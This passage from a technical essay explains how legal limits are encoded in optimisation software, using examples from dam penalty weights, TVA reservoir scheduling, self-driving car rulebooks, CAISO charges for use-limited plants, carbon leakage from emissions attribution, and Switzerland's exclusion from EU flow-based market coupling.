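This condition is why the penalty in the original example, which had 100 units of water, had to exceed the minimum release's shadow price of 40. With a penalty of exactly 40, every release from 0 to 30 scores the same.

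Shadow prices change, which makes the penalty weight hard to set. Jerez and colleagues point out that the weight must exceed the largest shadow price across all states in which the controller could still obey the rule. Engineers usually don't know that number in advance, so they tune the weight by trial. Suppose the dam's engineer chose a weight of 50, which worked for years until the price in the second period jumped from 60 to 90. Releasing nothing for the fish now incurs 1,500 in penalties but brings in 2,100 of extra revenue, so the penalty fails in the week when breaking the law is most profitable.

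Engineers often square the violation in the penalty, which gives a smoother function. In the dam, a shortfall of s would then gain 40s and incur a penalty of w s², so the most profitable shortfall is 20/w. This is 2 units with a weight of 10 and 0.2 with a weight of 100, and no finite weight brings it to zero. A release of 29.8 may be close enough for an engineer, but it is below the legal minimum. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* that, more generally, no finite weight makes a squared penalty exact if relaxing the rule slightly would improve the objective. Jerez and colleagues use a linear term to make the penalty exact and add a squared term for numerical stability.

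A very large penalty weight can cause numerical problems, even though in theory any weight above the threshold gives the same lawful plan. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that the weight can become so large that the solver no longer detects changes in the original objective. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so if a drought makes some violation unavoidable and the penalties come to 10¹⁸, adding 40 of revenue does not change the stored total.

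*Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) also warns that the penalty weight affects the solver's numerical behaviour when the hard-constrained problem is infeasible. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* (2004) gives an example in which a large weight makes the plant behave worse.

### The senior user who went short

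Weights are harder to set when many users compete for the same water. Much of the western United States follows the doctrine of prior appropriation, or "first in time, first in right". The user who first took water from the river is the most senior, and in a shortage the most junior users lose their water first. Modellers often represent this by giving senior users larger penalty weights. Israel and Lund show in *Priority Preserving Unit Penalties in Network Flow Modeling* (1999) that having the largest weight does not guarantee that the most senior user gets water first.

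In their example, 10 units of water arrive and each of five users wants 10. The senior user, with a weight of 80, takes water out at the top of the river and returns none. Any water it leaves serves two junior users in turn, neither of whom consumes it, and then reaches a fork, where it can serve either a third junior user or a fourth. The first junior user has a weight of 40, the second and third have weights that total 50, and the fourth has a weight of 10.

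If the senior user gets the water, all four juniors go short, and the penalty is 10 × (40 + 50 + 10) = 1,000. If the water stays in the river, only the senior user and the fourth junior go short, and the penalty is 10 × (80 + 10) = 900. The optimiser picks the plan with the lower penalty, so the senior user goes short.

This happens because one unit left in the river serves three juniors and avoids penalties of 90, so the senior user's weight has to exceed 90. If 30% of the senior user's water returns to the river below the first junior, each unit taken deprives that junior of a full unit, for a penalty of 40. The next two juniors each lose only 0.7 of a unit, for a combined penalty of 35. The threshold falls to 75, and the original weight of 80 would have been enough.

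The general rule is that a senior weight must exceed the combined junior weights along any path that the same unit of water could take instead. The size of each user's entitlement does not matter, because the rule concerns the next unit. Israel and Lund derive further conditions from it:

- **A junior upstream that returns most of its water.** If it returns 90%, cutting its supply by one unit leaves only a tenth of a unit more for a senior user downstream. The senior weight must be more than ten times the junior one.
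- **A junior claim to keep water in storage.** If the model penalises low storage every month, a unit held for 12 months avoids that penalty 12 times. A senior user who wants the water released needs a weight more than 12 times as large.

They turn these conditions into a small optimisation problem that finds suitable weights with the narrowest possible range. For six uses on the Truckee and Carson rivers in California and Nevada, the weights are 972, 428, 240, 101, 100 and 100. Multiplying by ten at each step, a common shortcut, would have given a range of 100,000 to 1.

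Ferreira's dissertation, *Deriving Unit Cost Coefficients for Linear Programming-Driven Priority-Based Simulations*, extends this method and describes the usual way of setting weights as "more art than science". People feel freer to tinker with a weight that nobody can explain, and Ferreira warns that this can deepen suspicion between parties already in dispute. *Determination of cost coefficients of a priority-based water allocation linear programming model* (Chou and Wu, 2014) also derives weights by listing the paths that water can take, and applies its method to two reservoirs in northern Taiwan.

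### Solving one level at a time

With a priority order, modellers don't have to weigh one level against another. RiverWare uses preemptive goal programming, which solves the problem for the top level and then "freezes" the result by adding it as an equation. Every later solution must satisfy that equation, so a lower-priority goal cannot worsen the result for a higher one.

Enforcing a strict priority order requires an extra solve for each level. This hardly matters for a river schedule, but a vehicle may have to replan ten or more times a second. Hajieghrary and colleagues, who work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, tested in simulation whether a single weighted problem could replace a ranking of safety, legal and comfort rules. Engineers commonly give such tiers widely separated weights, here in the ratio 100:10:1. These weights put the tiers in the right order but gave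 the comfort rules a weight of only 10. In two types of traffic scenario, those rules needed at least about 89 to prevail over the vehicle's performance objective.

No single set of weights reproduced the ranked solution at every sampled moment of a drive. In one drive sampled every tenth of a second, weights that were correct at one step were still correct at the next in only 9 of 82 cases. The set of rules limiting the plan changed at almost every step, which probably explains this. Even so, one set of recalibrated weights respected the ranking better than the level-by-level method in 8 of 11 scenarios and worse in 3. Chance could explain that difference, but the result suggests that weights need not match the ranked solution at every moment to give good results over a whole drive.

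Vada and colleagues found a way to use weights without this problem. Their software first minimises the weighted violations alone, using weights calculated in advance to give the ranked result in every state the plant may reach. It then optimises performance in a separate step. They doubt that penalties added to the ordinary objective could achieve the same result in every state, and recommend strict ranking for the most important limits, such as those that trigger alarms or shutdowns.

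### How the Tennessee Valley Authority schedules its dams

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that runs 29 conventional hydropower plants in the south-eastern United States. Biddle, in *Optimizing the TVA Reservoir System Using RiverWare* (2001), reports that the TVA began using RiverWare's optimiser for daily scheduling in May 2000, after running it alongside the older method for about two years. The optimiser gives first priority to the physical limits of the reservoirs and plants. The policy constraints are second, and cover flood storage, navigation depths, minimum flows, lake levels for recreation and special requests such as community events. The optimiser then uses the remaining flexibility to maximise the economic value of hydropower.

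According to Magee, Jacks and Zagona's *Scheduling TVA's Reservoirs with RiverWare*, TVA was using two linked models by 2010. One plans up to two weeks ahead in six-hour steps and sets how much water each reservoir releases each day. The other covers two days in hourly steps and must keep to those daily totals, but it can move generation to the hours when power is worth most. Staff rerun both models as conditions change and sometimes alter the schedule by hand before sending it to the control centre.

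The models contain more than 900 policy constraints, which staff switch on and off with the season. All are soft, so TVA still gets a schedule in a dry week. Several constraints often share a priority level, and someone has to decide how to divide a shortage among them. Suppose three lakes cannot all stay at their summer level, and the dams could leave either one lake 10 centimetres low or all three 4 centimetres low. Minimising the total shortfall would leave one lake low, because 10 is less than 12, while minimising the largest shortfall would leave all three slightly low. For most goals, TVA minimises the largest shortfall first, then the next largest, and so on.

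TVA has since used power value in a more elaborate way. *TVA River Management & Hydropower Optimization*, an undated set of slides by Miller, a TVA hydrologist, describes how RiverWare exchanges results with a model of the whole power system. RiverWare calculates the lowest and highest possible hydropower output for each hour, and the total for ten days. The power model then calculates the output within those limits that would suit the grid best. RiverWare schedules the dams to match this as closely as it can, and the power model plans the other power stations around the result. TVA runs the process several times a day.

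### Where the legal ranking runs out

TVA's practice of putting power last has a basis in the TVA Act of 1933, which directs the corporation to regulate the river primarily for navigation and flood control, and to generate electricity "so far as may be consistent with such purposes". This passage does not rank navigation against flood control, although they conflict because boats need water in the reservoirs and flood control needs empty space. It also does not rank recreation or water quality, which TVA has to manage too. TVA therefore largely decides the order of the 900 constraints itself, and Biddle reports that staff can change it before a run.

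Operators' priorities can also differ from the order of legal rights. On the Truckee River, a 1935 agreement sets seasonal flows, known as the Floriston rates, near the state line. These flows are not a water right, but operators give them the highest priority. Seniority under a 1944 court decree applies only when the river cannot meet these flows, and it then determines who goes short. For environmental uses, Israel and Lund find it difficult to say who should set the priority. They suggest running the model with several rankings to see who gains and loses under each.

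Even where the law ranks users clearly, people may not apply the ranking strictly. Israel and Lund write that prior appropriation is rarely enforced strictly, and that in a shortage senior users more often accept a cut so that others get some water. Software that follows only the doctrine would be harsher than practice, much as the programmers' speeding software issued more tickets than a police officer would.

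Their remedy is to split the senior entitlement. Suppose a senior and a junior user are each entitled to 10 units and the river has 12. Strict seniority gives them 10 and 2. If the senior user's last 3 units rank below the junior user's claim, the result is 7 and 5. In a wet year both users get their full 10 units, so the split has no effect. The modeller still needs some authority for choosing 3 units over 2 or 4.

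A strict priority order can also accept a large violation of one constraint to slightly reduce the violation of a higher-ranked one. Vada and colleagues give an example with three violations, listed from highest to lowest priority. The software ranks 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000 above 0.10, 0.011 and 0 because the second number is smaller, and it ignores the third. This ranking holds even if the difference of 0.001 is smaller than the measurement error.

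An engineer can reduce this problem by adding a tolerance at each level, so that tiny differences do not count. The optimiser will then use the tolerance. In the drought, with the fish rule first and a tolerance of one unit, the fish get 29 units and the town gets 11. An engineer can also put two rules on the same level and weigh them against each other, but must then choose weights again. A strict order suits rules that no gain at a lower level could justify breaching, and probably few legal rules are like that.

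### Rules left unranked

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose the rulebook, a format they developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that gives a plan a violation score of zero or more. Some rules rank above others, some rank equally, and some pairs can be left unranked. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

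They illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths, listed from shortest to longest.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. The rules on lane keeping and clearance rank between them, but are not ranked against each other. Under this ordering, A is the worst path and C is better than D, but B and C cannot be ranked. The car takes B if lane keeping outranks clearance, and C if the reverse is true.

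The car still has to choose when rules are unranked, so Censi and colleagues expect developers to add rankings until the planning software has a complete order. Leaving rules unranked shows which choices come from the law and which come from the manufacturer. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators rather than engineers should set the priorities for safety and liability, after public debate.

In one of their experiments, such a choice determines which vehicle a simulated car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. It needs almost 13 metres to stop at the permitted braking rate, so it cannot avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. If collisions that are the car's own fault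 rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving on the wrong side, which protects the company from blame but makes the crash harder.

Rulebooks do not treat any situation as infeasible. Even when every outcome is terrible, the software compares the violations and picks the least bad outcome. The scores therefore have to measure how badly a plan breaks each rule. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above it, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed, because under a flat score for any breach, a speeding car would not improve its score by slowing down again. The traffic code may support either measure, but they favour different ways of driving.

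Later research treats weights and strict rankings as special cases of a rulebook. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a weighted sum is the case where all the rules have equal rank, and a strict priority order is the case where every rule ranks above or below every other. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) also builds on this idea.

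Scale remains a concern. In 2019 nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, while Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They also show that, in general, a new rule is certain to preserve existing comparisons only if it goes at the bottom of the ranking. A new safety law would rarely belong there, so whoever adds one has to check how it changes the car's existing choices.

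## Rules that reach beyond the optimiser's time horizon or territory

The model of the two-period dam covered both periods and all the water, so an engineer could write the minimum release directly into it. Other rules cover a longer period than the model, or only part of its territory. An air permit may limit a power plant to 500 running hours a year, but the optimiser schedules the plant only one day ahead. California charges for carbon emissions, but the market that supplies the state also schedules plants in states with no such charge.

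### A year's limit in a one-day problem

A plant whose permit allows 500 hours of operation a year can run all day today without breaking it, so the limit has no effect on a one-day plan until the hours are almost gone. Dividing the limit into daily rations of about 1.4 hours would be lawful, but the plant would waste hours on mild days and stand idle for most of a heatwave.

A better method is to charge the plant for each hour it runs. An hour's margin is what the plant earns in that hour after fuel and other running costs. If the operator knew every margin in advance, the best plan would be to run in the 500 most profitable hours. The daily optimiser needs only the margin in the 500th most profitable hour to reproduce this plan. If that margin is the hourly charge, only those 500 hours earn enough to cover it. The charge is the shadow price of the permit's limit, and it is zero if fewer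 than 500 hours are profitable.

Suppose the kth most profitable hour earns 100 − 0.1k per megawatt of capacity, so about 1,000 hours are profitable and the 500th earns 50. With a charge of 50, which guides the schedule but is never actually paid, the plant earns about 37,500 per megawatt a year. Without the charge, the optimiser runs the plant in every profitable hour. If those hours fall evenly over the year, the permit runs out at the end of June, when the plant has earned about 25,000 per megawatt.

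### When the forecast is wrong

Nobody knows in January what the 500th margin will be, so the charge depends on a forecast. The table shows what happens if the operator keeps the charge at 50 all year but every margin turns out 20% lower or higher than forecast.

| Actual margins | Correct charge | Hours used | Lost profit per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 40 | 375 | About 5,600 |
| As forecast | 50 | 500 | None |
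| 20% higher | 60 | 500, with none left after early November | About 2,500 |

In the first case, the plant ends the year with 125 unused hours, and other plants on the grid have probably burned more expensive fuel in its place. In the last case, the loss looks small only because the profitable hours are spread evenly over the year. If the highest prices come in December, the plant misses them all, and the grid may lack its output when supply is shortest.

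The charge does not enforce the permit either. If margins were 20% higher, 583 hours would each earn more than 50, and the optimiser would use all of them. The software still needs a counter that stops the plant at 500 hours.

Regular updates reduce the damage. In the year of high margins, the plant has used 292 hours by the end of June, leaving 208. Even if the operator keeps the old forecast for the rest of the year, the smaller balance raises the charge to about 58. The remaining hours then last until late November instead of early November, and further updates would make them last longer.

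### How California calculates the charge

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and its wholesale market, calculates charges like these for plants it calls use-limited resources. A plant qualifies if it has a limit on its starts, running hours or energy output that the market cannot account for within its time horizon, and if its operator can choose when it runs. A wind farm would fail the last condition. The limit may come from the plant's design or from environmental rules. According to CAISO's *Opportunity Cost Calculation for Use-Limited Resources*, limits in contracts counted only until November 2021. Owners negotiate their own contracts, so counting those limits permanently might have let them make a plant artificially scarce.

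The market did not always have such a charge. A technical appendix by CAISO gives the example of a plant limited to 200 running hours a month in a day-ahead market that is optimised over a single day. Under the older rules, owners could state their start-up and running costs in one of two ways. The first followed daily fuel prices but let the software apply only daily limits, while the second allowed for monthly and annual ones (Troutman Energy Report, 2018). CAISO (2018) told the federal energy regulator that owners often chose the second because its higher price cap let them include the value of a scarce start. The regulator accepted the new method in June 2018, according to a later CAISO filing.

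CAISO first has to convert the legal limit into units its model can use. Its 2018 filing describes how a cap on a gas plant's emissions can become limits on the plant's starts, running hours and megawatt-hours. Each kind of limit then gets its own charge.

To calculate a charge, CAISO runs a model that uses forecast hourly prices to schedule the plant for maximum profit over the whole period of the limit. It then runs the model again with one fewer use, and the charge is the lost profit. This method generalises the 500th-hour rule and also works for plants that must stay on for several hours once they start, whose hours can't simply be ranked one by one.

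CAISO can hold back 10% of a plant's remaining allowance as a reserve, so the reserve shrinks during the year. For a plant with 300 starts a year, the first run allows 270 starts and the second 269. If the plant has used 100 starts by the end of April, the model plans with 180 of the remaining 200. In the earlier example, planning for 450 hours instead of 500 would raise the charge from 50 to 55.

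The price forecast starts from last year's price in the same hour. CAISO divides that price by that hour's cost of gas and carbon, adjusts the ratio in line with electricity futures, and multiplies it by the expected cost of gas and carbon. Suppose power cost $60 in one hour last year, when gas was $4 per million British thermal units and carbon $30 a tonne. Burning that much gas emits about 0.053 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so gas and carbon together cost $5.59 and the ratio is 10.7. If futures suggest a ratio 10% higher, gas rises to $5 and the carbon price is unchanged, the forecast for that hour is about $78.

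This method copies the pattern of last year's prices. For an annual limit, the number of expensive hours in the year matters most, so a heatwave that arrives in September instead of August does little harm. For a monthly limit, the same shift would make the charge too high in August and too low in September. CAISO recalculates the charges every month. If it can't update them all, it prioritises plants that are using up their limits faster than the last calculation predicted.

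Some plants have several limits, such as 20 starts a month and 140 a year. The model enforces both and produces one charge that reflects their combined effect. If a limit is too complex for the model, the owner and CAISO negotiate a charge, and they may have to renegotiate it when the plant's air permit changes.

CAISO itself calculates the charge that protects a plant's permit, partly because the charge also raises the plant's bid, and an owner free to set it might use the permit as an excuse to push up prices. CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee (2016) described the aim as letting bids reflect the cost of limits on starts, emissions and running time while still restraining market power. For starts and minimum running costs, the calculated charge raises the ceiling on what the owner may bid.

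San Diego Gas & Electric, a utility, worried that CAISO would set the ceiling too low, so that a plant could use up its permit early and face penalties for being unavailable. CAISO (2018) replied that it could adjust the reserve, and that a plant that had reached its limit could avoid the penalties by declaring a special type of outage. The outage protects the owner if the forecast is wrong, but the grid still loses the plant's output.

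### A carbon price that stops at the state line

A model can also use a charge to represent a law that covers only some of the plants. California's climate law of 2006 requires the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to count the emissions from all electricity the state consumes, including imports. It also requires CARB to minimise leakage, an increase in emissions elsewhere caused by the state's own rules.

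Deciding which plant produced an import is difficult. CAISO has run the Western Energy Imbalance Market since 2014. The market adjusts output in real time across 25 areas (Bautista Alderete, 2026, *Western Energy Markets benefits report*). Power from all these areas mixes on the same lines, so no instrument can trace a Californian import to a particular plant. Instead, the optimiser assigns imports to outside plants that have offered to supply California, choosing the plants that minimise total cost, including carbon. Engineers and regulators call this step attribution.

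Suppose a dam in another state already serves local demand, and California needs one more megawatt-hour. A coal plant near the dam has spare capacity, costs 25 and emits 1 tonne of carbon per megawatt-hour. A Californian gas plant costs 35 and emits 0.45 tonnes. Carbon costs 30 a tonne in California and nothing outside.

| Source of the extra megawatt-hour | Generation | Carbon charge | Total cost | Extra emissions (tonnes) |
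|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian gas | 35 | 13.5 | 48.5 | 0.45 |
| Coal, with hydropower assigned to California | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Coal assigned to California | 25 | 30 | 55 | 1 |

The optimiser assigns a megawatt-hour of hydropower to California and replaces it at home with coal. This costs 25, much less than running the gas plant. Emissions rise by 1 tonne instead of the 0.45 tonnes the gas plant would have emitted, although nobody has evaded a charge. If the coal plant had paid for its carbon, it would have cost 55 and the gas plant would have run. When another plant replaces assigned power in this way, CAISO calls it secondary dispatch.

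The algebra shows where the rule loses its grip. For an outside plant, let g be its output, a the part of it that the optimiser assigns to California, c its cost and e its emissions, both per megawatt-hour. With a carbon price of p, the plant adds this to the objective:

c g + p e a

The plant's emissions, e g, depend on its output, while the carbon charge depends on which power the optimiser assigns to California's imports. As long as dams outside California produce at least as much power as the state imports, and their owners offer it, the optimiser can assign only hydropower to those imports, and the charge is zero however much the coal plants generate.

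A higher carbon price makes this worse. At 60 a tonne, the gas plant costs 62 and the coal still costs 25, so the gap grows from 23.5 to 37. Only 10 of the original 23.5 is a real saving in generation cost. The other 13.5 is the carbon charge the Californian plant would have paid.

The dam's situation matters just as much. If it had been about to spill water past its turbines, the extra megawatt-hour could actually have come from hydropower, not just been attributed to it. Emissions would then not have risen, and a carbon charge of zero would have been correct. The attribution rule gives the same result whether or not the dam is about to spill.

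### What the regulator found

In 2015 CARB concluded that the market's design did not count all the emissions from Californian imports and caused leakage. CARB's *EIM Outstanding Emissions* (2025) estimates the missing amount at 527,460 tonnes in 2016, 1,283,597 in 2021 and 1,067,067 in 2024, and at about 8.4 million tonnes in total for the nine years from 2016 to 2024. The 2021 figure is probably too high, because the market data for part of that year wrongly included transfers that Los Angeles had scheduled in advance.

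These figures do not measure how much the market raised emissions. In the coal example, the accounts omit a full tonne, but emissions are only 0.55 tonnes higher than with Californian gas. For the power that California imported, the increase could be much smaller than CARB's total, and emissions may even have fallen if the imports replaced dirtier plants in the state.

CARB makes up for the missing emissions by retiring allowances, the permits that Californian companies need for each tonne they emit. Until March 2019 it retired allowances that had gone unsold at auction for more than two years. Since then it has taken them from the free allowances of utilities that buy power through the market. Retiring allowances leaves fewer for other emitters, which can offset the missing tonnes in the state's total.

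The optimiser still sends out the same plan, though, because CARB retires the allowances after the event. The coal plant in the example still costs 25 when the software compares it with gas. Retirement corrects the state's accounts, and its cost falls on Californian utilities and probably their customers.

### Tying the assignment to extra output

A rule that assigned only extra output to California would deal with the cause. Let b be what an outside plant would have produced if California had imported nothing. The optimiser would then need this constraint:

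a ≤ g − b

In the example, the dam would have produced the same output anyway, so g − b is zero and there is nothing to assign. Only the coal plant has extra output, so it would have to bear the charge of 30, and gas would run.

Nobody can observe b, because it describes a hypothetical day. CAISO proposed to calculate it by solving the problem twice, first without transfers to California and then with them. CAISO admitted in its proposal that no two-pass method could eliminate all secondary dispatch, and that it also had to consider the solver's performance and keep prices consistent with the plan.

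CAISO later turned to a simpler cap. It limits the amount an outside plant can offer to California to the difference between the plant's upper limit in the market and its base schedule, the output its operator has already planned. Powerex described this in its comments on the proposal. In effect, the cap replaces g with the most the plant could produce:

a ≤ u − b

Suppose a dam has a base schedule of 100 megawatts and an upper limit of 140. The cap allows the optimiser to assign 40 megawatts to California even if the dam keeps producing 100 and a coal plant supplies the other 40. The cap does prevent the simplest version of the problem, because a dam already running at its upper limit can offer nothing. But it also depends on a base schedule that operators prepare themselves, and a lower schedule lets the optimiser assign more. The Indus treaty's storage cap similarly depends on India's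 forecast of demand.

CARB's yearly estimates can't show how much the cap helped. They have stayed above 900,000 tonnes every year since 2020, but the market has also grown.

California could avoid the problem of b by charging every import as if it came from coal. In the example, the charge on the hydropower would then be 30, and gas would run. However, power from an outside wind farm with spare output at 20 per megawatt-hour would cost 50 after the charge. Gas at 48.5 would replace it too, and emissions would rise by 0.45 tonnes when they could have stayed level.

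CAISO also had to respect political limits. Slides by Tretheway, a market designer at CAISO, list the principles for any solution: plants outside California take part voluntarily, they face a carbon obligation comparable to that of Californian plants, and California's carbon costs must not affect prices in other states. The last principle rules out the most direct remedy, charging every plant in the market for its emissions, because customers in Utah would then pay a carbon price that their state never adopted.

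### Fair accounts and real effects

Attribution has a reasonable defence. Nobody can trace electricity through a grid, so any claim about whose power came from which plant is a convention. A good convention counts every megawatt-hour once and assigns it to someone. California also has no authority over power that other states generate for themselves. A buyer who contracts for hydropower can ordinarily call it hydropower, regardless of what the seller's other customers then use.

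The Center for Resource Solutions (2025), a non-profit that certifies renewable energy, defends a related form of accounting, in which customers' emissions depend on the certificates they hold for clean power. The customers' total may differ from the generators' emissions in a single reporting interval. The Center calls this temporary mismatch "expected—and necessary" and argues that the accounts stay sound over the full period in which power and certificates change hands.

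This defence works only if the dam's home state gives up its claim to the assigned power. Suppose the dam used to supply 100 megawatt-hours to local customers, and California takes one of them on paper. The local customers now have 99 megawatt-hours of hydropower and one of coal, so their accounts should show average emissions of 0.01 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which adds up to the full tonne from the coal. If the local utility keeps reporting 100% hydropower, two groups of customers claim the same clean megawatt-hour and neither account includes the tonne of coal emissions.

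Brattle's *Enhancing GHG Accounting and Dispatch Support in CAISO and SPP Markets* (2025) distinguishes several measures that people often confuse. Average emissions cover all the power in an area, while marginal emissions are those of the plant that responds to a change in demand. The residual mix is the power left for other customers after some have claimed particular plants. In the example, the area's average is about 0.01 tonnes per megawatt-hour and its marginal rate is 1 tonne. Both figures are correct, but only the marginal rate measures the effect of California's purchase.

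Powerex (2022) argues against attribution on the grounds that the market's design leads it to run more coal and gas plants for California while treating the imports as clean hydropower. Powerex sells hydropower from British Columbia, so it would probably gain from rules that charged coal and gas imports for their carbon. That is a reason to check its estimates carefully, but CARB found the same mechanism and CAISO acknowledged it.

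Counting only imports can also miss benefits. At midday California often has more solar power than it can use. Exporting a surplus megawatt-hour to an area that would otherwise burn coal avoids a tonne of emissions there. CAISO slides present both this effect and secondary dispatch as results of least-cost planning. CAISO's *Cost savings for participants in both markets continue to grow* estimates that regional trading has avoided 1,296,262 tonnes since 2015 by using renewable power that operators would have turned off. This is far below CARB's 8.4 million tonnes, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first estimates avoided emissions and the second estimates emissions missing from the accounts.

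Attribution is therefore a defensible way to divide up emissions, provided that the other states accept their share, but a poor way to choose which plant to run. CAISO's optimiser uses the same assignment for both, so a convention that may be fair in an annual report can still give a coal plant the wrong price.

### The day-ahead market of 2026

On 1 May 2026 CAISO opened the Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM), which plans the next day's output across several areas at once. It began with CAISO's own area and two run by the utility PacifiCorp. Portland General Electric's *PGE Launches Day-Ahead Energy Market Operations, Unlocking New Savings for Customers* (2026) announced a third utility area's move to day-ahead operations on 1 October.

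EDAM also assigns outside power to California, now a day ahead as well as in real time. CAISO has designed a version for states that limit emissions without pricing them. Spewak's *CAISO Greenhouse Gas Market Design and Evolution for Diverse Regional GHG Policy* describes a zone with a maximum emissions rate. The optimiser finds the cheapest plan that stays within that rate, using plants already designated for the zone's customers and outside plants offered voluntarily.

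Here the rule is a constraint instead of a charge, but it still applies to assigned power. Suppose the emissions limit is 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour and the zone's gas plants emit 0.45. The zone needs about 56% of its power from clean plants to meet the limit. If the optimiser can assign it hydropower that was already running elsewhere, the zone can comply on paper while a coal plant replaces that hydropower.

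In the first three months, most of the outside power that the day-ahead market assigned to California came from gas plants in PacifiCorp's eastern area (Hildebrandt, 2026, *Department of Market Monitoring report*). The amounts and the carbon prices were lower around midday, when solar output is high. The result is mildly encouraging because these imports carried a carbon cost, unlike the hydropower in the example.

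It does not rule out secondary dispatch, because coal can replace gas too. Suppose an outside gas plant already serves local demand and emits 0.45 tonnes. Assigning its output to California adds a carbon charge of 13.5, and the coal that replaces it costs 25. The total of 38.5 is still cheaper than Californian gas at 48.5. The accounts record 0.45 tonnes, but emissions have risen by 1 tonne. To detect this, an analyst would have to know which plants would have run without the Californian demand, which can't be worked out from the mix of assigned fuels. The sample is also small, covering three areas over three months of one summer.

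EDAM's financial benefits are modest so far. CAISO reports savings of $11.38 million in the first two months and $21.40 million in the third quarter. The real-time market, which covers far more of the West, saved $520 million in the same quarter. Bautista Alderete counts revenues from greenhouse gas attribution among EDAM's benefits, so the total includes more than savings in fuel and other operating costs.

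CARB has extended its correction to the new market, EDAM. CARB's *Updated Informative Digest* describes amendments that cover EDAM in the state's emissions reporting rules. The board approved the amendments at a hearing on 28 and 29 May. They took effect on 1 September, four months after the market opened, according to CARB's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2026). A CARB notice shows that a companion rule now refers to "CAISO Markets Outstanding Emissions". The utility Southern California Edison had asked CARB to leave EDAM out of the calculation until more data were available, arguing that utilities needed their free allowances to keep electricity affordable.

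In August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, asked CAISO to publish the methods that would explain discrepancies in its public EDAM figures (DiGangi, 2026, *CAISO's load-balancing EDAM math doesn't add up, says CPUC staff*). Outsiders need consistent figures for output and transfers to estimate which plants replaced the power that California claimed.

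## Who may add a limit: Switzerland and the European electricity market

California's carbon price applied only within the state, but electricity crossed the state's borders. Switzerland had a similar problem with physical limits. Its grid has 41 lines to neighbouring countries, and power that those countries trade with one another flows through it. Engineers knew how much the Swiss lines could carry and could have written each limit as a single inequality. But Switzerland is outside the EU and has no electricity agreement with it, so until March 2026 its grid operator, Swissgrid, could not add those inequalities to the software that runs the European market.

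### How the market checks a trade

Each day an optimiser called Euphemia matches orders to buy and sell electricity for the next day across most of the EU. It accepts the combination of orders that produces the largest total gain from trade within the limits of the grid. It also allocates cross-border capacity, so traders don't have to buy that separately.

A fixed cap on each border is the simplest way to limit trade. It works poorly in a tightly connected grid, because electricity traded between two countries also flows over other countries' lines. Operators therefore have to divide the capacity among borders before they know which trades will be worth most.

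Flow-based coupling puts the limits on individual lines and transformers instead. Schönheit and Marjanović (2024) describe the calculation in *Introducing advanced hybrid coupling*. Two days ahead, grid operators merge their forecasts into one model and list the elements that could restrict trade, often assuming that another part of the grid has failed. For each element, they calculate the share of every possible trade that would flow through it. They drop an element if no trade between two zones would send at least 5% of its volume through it.

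They also calculate the room on each element. This is its maximum flow, minus the flow that would exist without any trade inside the region, minus a safety margin. The optimiser then has to satisfy one constraint for each element:

share₁ × trade₁ + share₂ × trade₂ + … ≤ room

The main region that uses this method, Core, covers 13 countries, from France to Romania. An element that is not on the list has no constraint, however full it is, and the list included no Swiss elements. The power exchange EPEX SPOT wrote in *Missing Swiss-EU electricity agreement endangers achievements of EU Internal Energy Market* (2021) that the calculation treated Switzerland as a "copperplate", a sheet of metal through which any amount of power can pass.

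### A triangle of three lines

Suppose that France, Germany and Switzerland are three points joined by three equal lines, and that a French power station sells electricity to a German customer. Two-thirds of the power flows along the direct line and one-third flows through Switzerland, because the Swiss route consists of two lines and so has twice the resistance.

If the line from France into Switzerland has 100 megawatts (MW) to spare, the trade T must satisfy T/3 ≤ 100, so it can be at most 300 MW.

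Suppose the direct line has 400 MW of spare capacity and the optimiser includes a limit for that line only. The constraint is 2T/3 ≤ 400, so T can be as high as 600 MW. At that level, 200 MW flows into Switzerland over a line with room for 100 MW.

If power costs €20 more per megawatt-hour in Germany than in France, the additional 300 MW of trade appears to gain €6,000 an hour. The Swiss limit would have a shadow price of €60 per megawatt-hour, because raising the limit by one megawatt would allow three more megawatts of trade.

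Swiss imports need the same line. If Switzerland buys S megawatts from France, two-thirds of that power comes in directly, and the full constraint is:

T/3 + 2S/3 ≤ 100

Switzerland could import 150 MW if France and Germany did not trade, and nothing if they traded 300 MW. If they traded 600 MW, Switzerland would have to export 150 MW to France (S = −150) to bring the line back within its limit. That would be difficult on a winter evening, when the country usually needs imports.

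### The 70% rule

A 2019 EU regulation requires grid operators to make at least 70% of each listed element's capacity available for trade between zones. This rule is meant to stop operators from relieving congestion at home by cutting trade with other countries. Many operators had exemptions or plans that let them start lower, but the full 70% has generally applied since the beginning of 2026.

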